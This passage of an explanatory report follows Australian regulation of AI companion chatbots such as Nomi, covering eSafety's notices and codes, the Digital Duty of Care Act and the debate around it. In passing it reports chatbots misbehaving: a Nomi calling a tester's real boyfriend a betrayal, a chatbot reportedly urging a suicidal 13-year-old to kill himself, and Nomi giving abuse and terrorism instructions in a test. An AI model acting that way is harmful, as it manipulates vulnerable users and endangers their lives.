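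Common Sense Media's testers saw one way such a drift might begin. Duffy reports that when one tester asked a Nomi whether having a real boyfriend made her unfaithful to it, it answered that being with someone else would be a betrayal. The organisation's survey of American teenagers is more reassuring: 31% considered conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with friends, but 80% of the teenagers who used companions still spent more time with real friends.

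Cause and effect are hard to separate here. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a large study that followed people over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on generative AI, partly because people used it for company and escape. If unhappy people seek out chatbots, finding that heavy users are lonelier does not prove that chatbots caused their loneliness. To settle the question for Nomi, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use the app and follow them for many months.

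Some people who have seen the harm firsthand still believe companion chatbots have benefits. A counsellor told McLennan that a chatbot had urged her suicidal 13-year-old client to kill himself, though triple j hack could not verify her account. She still thought companions can give warmth and validation to young people who have no community. Fraser, who had read McCarthy's transcript, told ABC that talking to a chatbot is far better than feeling lonely and isolated. He could imagine doctors prescribing one as part of a patient's treatment, as long as mental health professionals monitored its use.

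## The calls for regulation and what eSafety and Parliament did

Ciriello ended his April 2025 article by asking lawmakers to consider banning AI companions that foster emotional connections without essential safeguards. He counted detecting mental health crises and directing users to professional help among those safeguards. He also called on regulators to act swiftly, imposing large fines on companies whose chatbots incite illegal activities and shutting down repeat offenders. He asked parents, carers and teachers to talk to young people about the apps.

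A company could avoid the proposed ban by adding the safeguards. Ciriello also called for fines and complained that eSafety "has vowed to do just this" but had not yet cracked down on any AI companion. Six months later, eSafety sent legal notices to four AI companion companies, including Glimpse AI.

### New codes and four reporting notices

Rules on age-restricted material were already in preparation when Ciriello tested Nomi. eSafety registered three of the industry's codes on 27 June 2025 and the other six on 9 September, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Digital Duty of Care* (2025). Since 9 March 2026, companies that run companion chatbots have had to protect children from sexually explicit and other age-inappropriate material, either by stopping the chatbot from producing it or by using age assurance to keep children away from it. The companies must also provide crisis and mental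 health information.

That last duty is close to the safeguard Ciriello asked for, so part of his first demand became law without a ban. Age assurance would not have changed his own session because, as an adult, he would have passed a genuine check. Adults in distress have to rely on the crisis information and the separate rules about unlawful material.

When a company breaks a code, eSafety first directs it to comply. The company risks a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million only if it disobeys that direction. The same maximum applies to the standards on unlawful material. Issuing a direction first is slower than the fines Ciriello had in mind, but it gives a company that made an honest mistake the chance to fix it.

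eSafety sent the reporting notices on 16 October 2025 to Glimpse AI, Character Technologies (which makes Character.AI), Chai Research and Chub AI. It asked the companies how they were protecting children, and any company that failed to answer faced penalties of up to A$825,000 a day. Inman Grant warned in eSafety's announcement, "If you fail to protect children or comply with Australian law, we will act."

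eSafety said it had picked services that were among the most popular companions with Australian children. That explains Character.AI, which reportedly had nearly 160,000 monthly users in Australia, better than it explains Nomi, which hardly any children turned out to have used. Ciriello's article may have helped to bring Nomi to the regulator's attention, but no published evidence connects the two. eSafety also said that its choice of companies did not in itself indicate how concerned it was about them. The notice to Glimpse AI is therefore not a sign that eSafety had accepted Ciriello's account.

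By the time eSafety published the answers on 23 March 2026, all four companies had changed something or promised to:

| Company | Response |
|---|---|
| Character.AI | Introduced age assurance for Australian users and removed open-ended chat for under-18s |
| Chai | Ended free access to chat, so users now need a paid subscription |
| Chub AI | Blocked users in Australia |
| Glimpse AI (Nomi) | Promised "further age assurance functionality" and reported better detection of child sexual exploitation and self-harm material |

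eSafety called these moves "positive developments", but they differ a good deal in strength. Character.AI removed the feature that worried the regulator from its service for children. Chai's subscription will put off some children, but paying for an app does not prove anyone's age. On age, Glimpse AI offered only a promise. Chub AI's departure is the nearest thing to the shutdowns Ciriello wanted, and eSafety achieved it with a list of questions and no fine.

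### Whether Australia had enough evidence to act

The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, published an article criticising eSafety's action two weeks after the notices. *Australian Regulator Takes Aim at Chatbots* (2025) accepted that more people were using chatbots but argued that evidence of their use in Australia, and of harm there, was limited. Its best example concerned the education minister, who told a press conference that AI chatbots were "now bullying kids" while launching a government-commissioned review of bullying that did not mention chatbots.

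The article asked whether Australia was responding to evidence or to anecdotes and a few highly publicised cases, most of them American. The anecdotes it quoted were reports that children, some only 10, talked to AI companions for up to five hours a day, at times sexually. It also pointed out that users help shape what a chatbot says, and that nobody had shown AI companions to be more likely than human ones to encourage bad ideas.

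AEI was right about the order of events, since eSafety registered the codes in September 2025 and did not survey children about AI companions until the following February. The survey found that 8% of children, or about 200,000 nationally, had tried an AI companion, and 4% had used one in the previous four weeks.

Evidence of harm in Australia is still limited. It consists mainly of tests such as Ciriello's and McCarthy's, the counsellor's unverified account of a 13-year-old client, and the 3% of young chatbot users who told eSafety that a chatbot had approved of something that might hurt them.

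The more a rule burdens people, the more evidence it needs. Showing a helpline to someone who talks of suicide is a very small burden, so a handful of credible cases justifies it. AEI's objection is stronger against age checks, because they require every adult user to give up some time and possibly some privacy. Chatbots also differ from human companions because a company can change its chatbot for all its users at once, which nobody can do with bad friends.

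### Why "nudify" services faced enforcement first

eSafety has taken a harder line with "nudify" services, which use AI to turn photographs of real people into fake nude or sexual images. Its formal warning of September 2025, under the standard on unlawful material, went to a provider of such services that AEI describes as a British technology company. Action by eSafety late that year led three widely used nudify services to withdraw from Australia. People had used them to make child sexual exploitation material in schools. The three later returned under a new owner, with mandatory age assurance.

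The first enforcement of the new age-restricted codes also concerned a nudify service. About two months after the rules took effect, eSafety gave a provider in Argentina 14 days to introduce protections for children. The site was receiving nearly 40,000 visits a month from Australia. If the provider did not comply, eSafety could seek penalties and order search engines to stop listing the site (eSafety, 2026).

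Several differences may explain why eSafety sent Glimpse AI questions but gave these companies warnings and directions. Nudify services harm identifiable people, including schoolchildren, whereas the child in Ciriello's session was fictional. The Argentine provider had ignored eSafety's approaches, and eSafety said it would be particularly strict with high-risk services that showed no willingness to cooperate. Glimpse AI had answered its notice and promised improvements. Nomi also had few young users in Australia.

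Glimpse AI may still have been breaking the law. It had not said that it reported child sexual exploitation material, as the standards on unlawful material require. That was reason enough to investigate a possible breach of an enforceable rule. The lack of a real victim would not be a defence, because the standards also cover AI-generated text.

eSafety appears to have taken no formal action against Glimpse AI in the first half of 2026. In June, Digital Policy Alert's entry on Nomi listed nothing after the March report. It gave the status as "under investigation", but that is the tracker's own label, and eSafety had announced no investigation. eSafety also described the direction to the Argentine provider as its first action against systemic non-compliance with the new codes, which rules out an earlier one against Nomi. It may have approached Glimpse AI privately, as it did the Argentine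 provider before acting in public.

By mid-2026, Ciriello's complaint was only partly out of date. eSafety had questioned companion chatbot companies and published their failings, and one of the companies had left Australia. But eSafety had not publicly fined or issued a direction to any of them.

### The Digital Duty of Care Act

Parliament acted later than eSafety but went further. In August 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent MP, complained that the government's promises to make AI safer meant little without legislation. Her statement, *Chaney dubious about devil in the AI detail* (2026), listed "emotionally intimate chatbots" among her constituents' worries. In September the government released a draft bill for a digital duty of care, which would legally require online services to reduce the risk of harm before it occurs. Services would have to assess the risks of their own design, whereas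 older rules mostly dealt with particular kinds of material.

Ciriello had asked how mandatory rules for high-risk AI would classify companions. It is unclear what became of those rules, but the digital duty of care, which ministers had listed among their AI safety priorities according to the Australian Government, brought chatbots into new legislation. Ciriello's question matters less for Nomi than it did in April 2025, because the new duty covers AI chatbots without requiring them to be classed as high-risk first.

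Companion chatbots became a separate issue in late October. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in a speech that stories of people calling a chatbot their best friend should be "a huge wake up call" for Parliament. The next day, 28 October, the House of Representatives passed the bill with an amendment from Chaney that the government supported. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, the amendment added to the bill's list of harms any chatbot material or conduct that simulates emotional intimacy and also fosters a child's dependence on it "in place of human relationships". Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that the amendment does not ban children from using chatbots.

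The amendment is the closest Parliament came to Ciriello's proposed ban, but it protects only children, while he was worried about adults too. It also deals with dependence, which his session did not test. A company that really kept children out would face little risk under the amendment, even if its adult customers became attached to its chatbot.

The bill then went to the Senate, where the government had no majority. The government made a deal with the Greens on 24 November, and Parliament passed the bill the next day. The votes were 36 to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). Reports of the final vote do not mention Chaney's amendment. It probably survived, because the government had supported it and the reported changes from the Greens deal concerned other things, mainly bigger fines and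 a right to sue.

The maximum fine is now A$109.2 million or 5% of a company's global revenue, whichever is larger. The percentage exceeds the fixed sum only for companies with revenue above about A$2.2 billion a year, so the fixed sum is almost certainly the one that applies to Glimpse AI, a firm of seven people. It is more than twice the previous maximum of A$49.5 million, but either fine would probably ruin so small a company, so the increase adds little deterrence in Nomi's case. Deterrence depends more on whether Glimpse AI expects eSafety to seek a penalty at all, and whether Australia could collect one from a company based in Baltimore.

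Communications Minister Anika Wells said the law would not cover low-risk small businesses, such as a café with a website. Glimpse AI is small, but it would struggle to show that a companion with an explicit mode is low-risk.

People harmed by a breach of the duty will be able to sue the company themselves. Called It's *Australia chatbot liability* (2026), which draws on an analysis of the bill by the news site CryptoSlate, says they will have to show that the company failed in its duty and that the failure substantially contributed to their harm. Courts will be able to award damages, including for emotional distress, or order the company to change its conduct or apologise. Someone harmed as a child will have until the age of 21 or six years from the harm, whichever is later, to bring a claim.

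According to the bill's explanatory memorandum, one harmful conversation does not by itself prove a breach. A user who had a conversation like Ciriello's would therefore need evidence beyond the transcript, such as proof that the company lacked filters it could reasonably have used. Ciriello reported in 2025 that Nomi's terms limited the company's liability for AI-related harm to US$100. No court has yet decided whether such a term could defeat a claim under the Act.

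None of this applies to Nomi yet. The duty and the right to sue begin 12 months after Royal Assent, the formal approval that turns a bill into law. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports that some other powers are already in effect. Under the September draft, the Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), new notice powers start the day after assent and the duty starts a year later. If the final Act follows the same timetable, assent has already happened and the duty will begin in late November or early December 2027.

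eSafety can already issue removal and blocking notices for nudify services, which are apps and websites that people mainly use to create fake nude images. These notices come close to the power Ciriello wanted for shutting down offenders, but they do not cover companion chatbots.

The new duty will eventually replace the codes and standards. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) says that the law supersedes the industry codes, but the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* describes a transition first. Until the duty begins, the codes and standards remain the main enforceable rules for Nomi.

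Ciriello had meanwhile come to support this broader approach. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) called a general duty of care an important first step in regulating companion chatbots. Henry Fraser is the Queensland lecturer who had read McCarthy's transcript.

### The censorship objection

The conservative opposition voted against the Act. Its leader, Angus Taylor, called it "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if the Liberal Party wins the 2028 election. Sarah Henderson, the party's communications spokesperson, said it relied on "undefined concepts of harm". The party said it wanted children protected, but in *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*, it objected that the draft gave the communications minister too much power and did too little to protect free speech and journalism.

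David Brat, the US ambassador, argued that if the law defines harm vaguely and the fines are very large, a cautious company will remove lawful material as well, because leaving it up is riskier. He also said the law would burden American companies more than their competitors.

Wells replied that the law was about protecting children from content that promotes things such as violence, coercion and hatred of women, not about "expressing an opinion". That describes the government's aim, but it does not answer Brat's point that companies may remove too much whatever the government intends.

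The objection is strongest for social media, where a company that deletes too much silences people speaking to one another. A companion chatbot has no political audience, and Australian rules already restricted most of what Ciriello reported, including instructions for child abuse and terrorism. Overcaution could still make Nomi less appealing to adults who value its lack of restrictions.

Chaney's amendment has the same weakness. Every companion chatbot simulates emotional intimacy, so the legal test depends on whether the chatbot fosters a child's dependence in place of human relationships, and the quoted wording does not say how to measure that. Companies will probably find it simpler to exclude children than to argue about it, and an app that calls itself adults-only would lose little by doing so.

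### Advice to parents and teachers

eSafety had acted on Ciriello's third demand two months before his article, publishing an advisory on chatbots and young people in February 2025. Even AEI praised the advice, saying it treated parents as capable people, and regretted that the argument over regulation was drawing attention away from it.

Ciriello advised parents to encourage real-life relationships, set clear boundaries, teach children to protect their privacy, watch for secrecy or over-reliance, and check chats regularly. Checking chats could expose a dangerous conversation, but a teenager who expects a parent to read everything may hide the app or stop confiding in anyone.

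Parents who look only for companion apps will miss most of what children do with chatbots. In eSafety's survey, 79% of children had used an AI companion or a general assistant, and nearly all of them had used an assistant. More than half of these users had turned to one for things people seek from a companion. For example, 22% had talked about their feelings or difficulties in their lives, and 20% had asked for mental health advice.

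eSafety presents the codes as a way to take some of this work off families. In its statement on their commencement, eSafety said they would ease the burden on parents, carers and schools, though Inman Grant conceded that no regulation would remove every risk.
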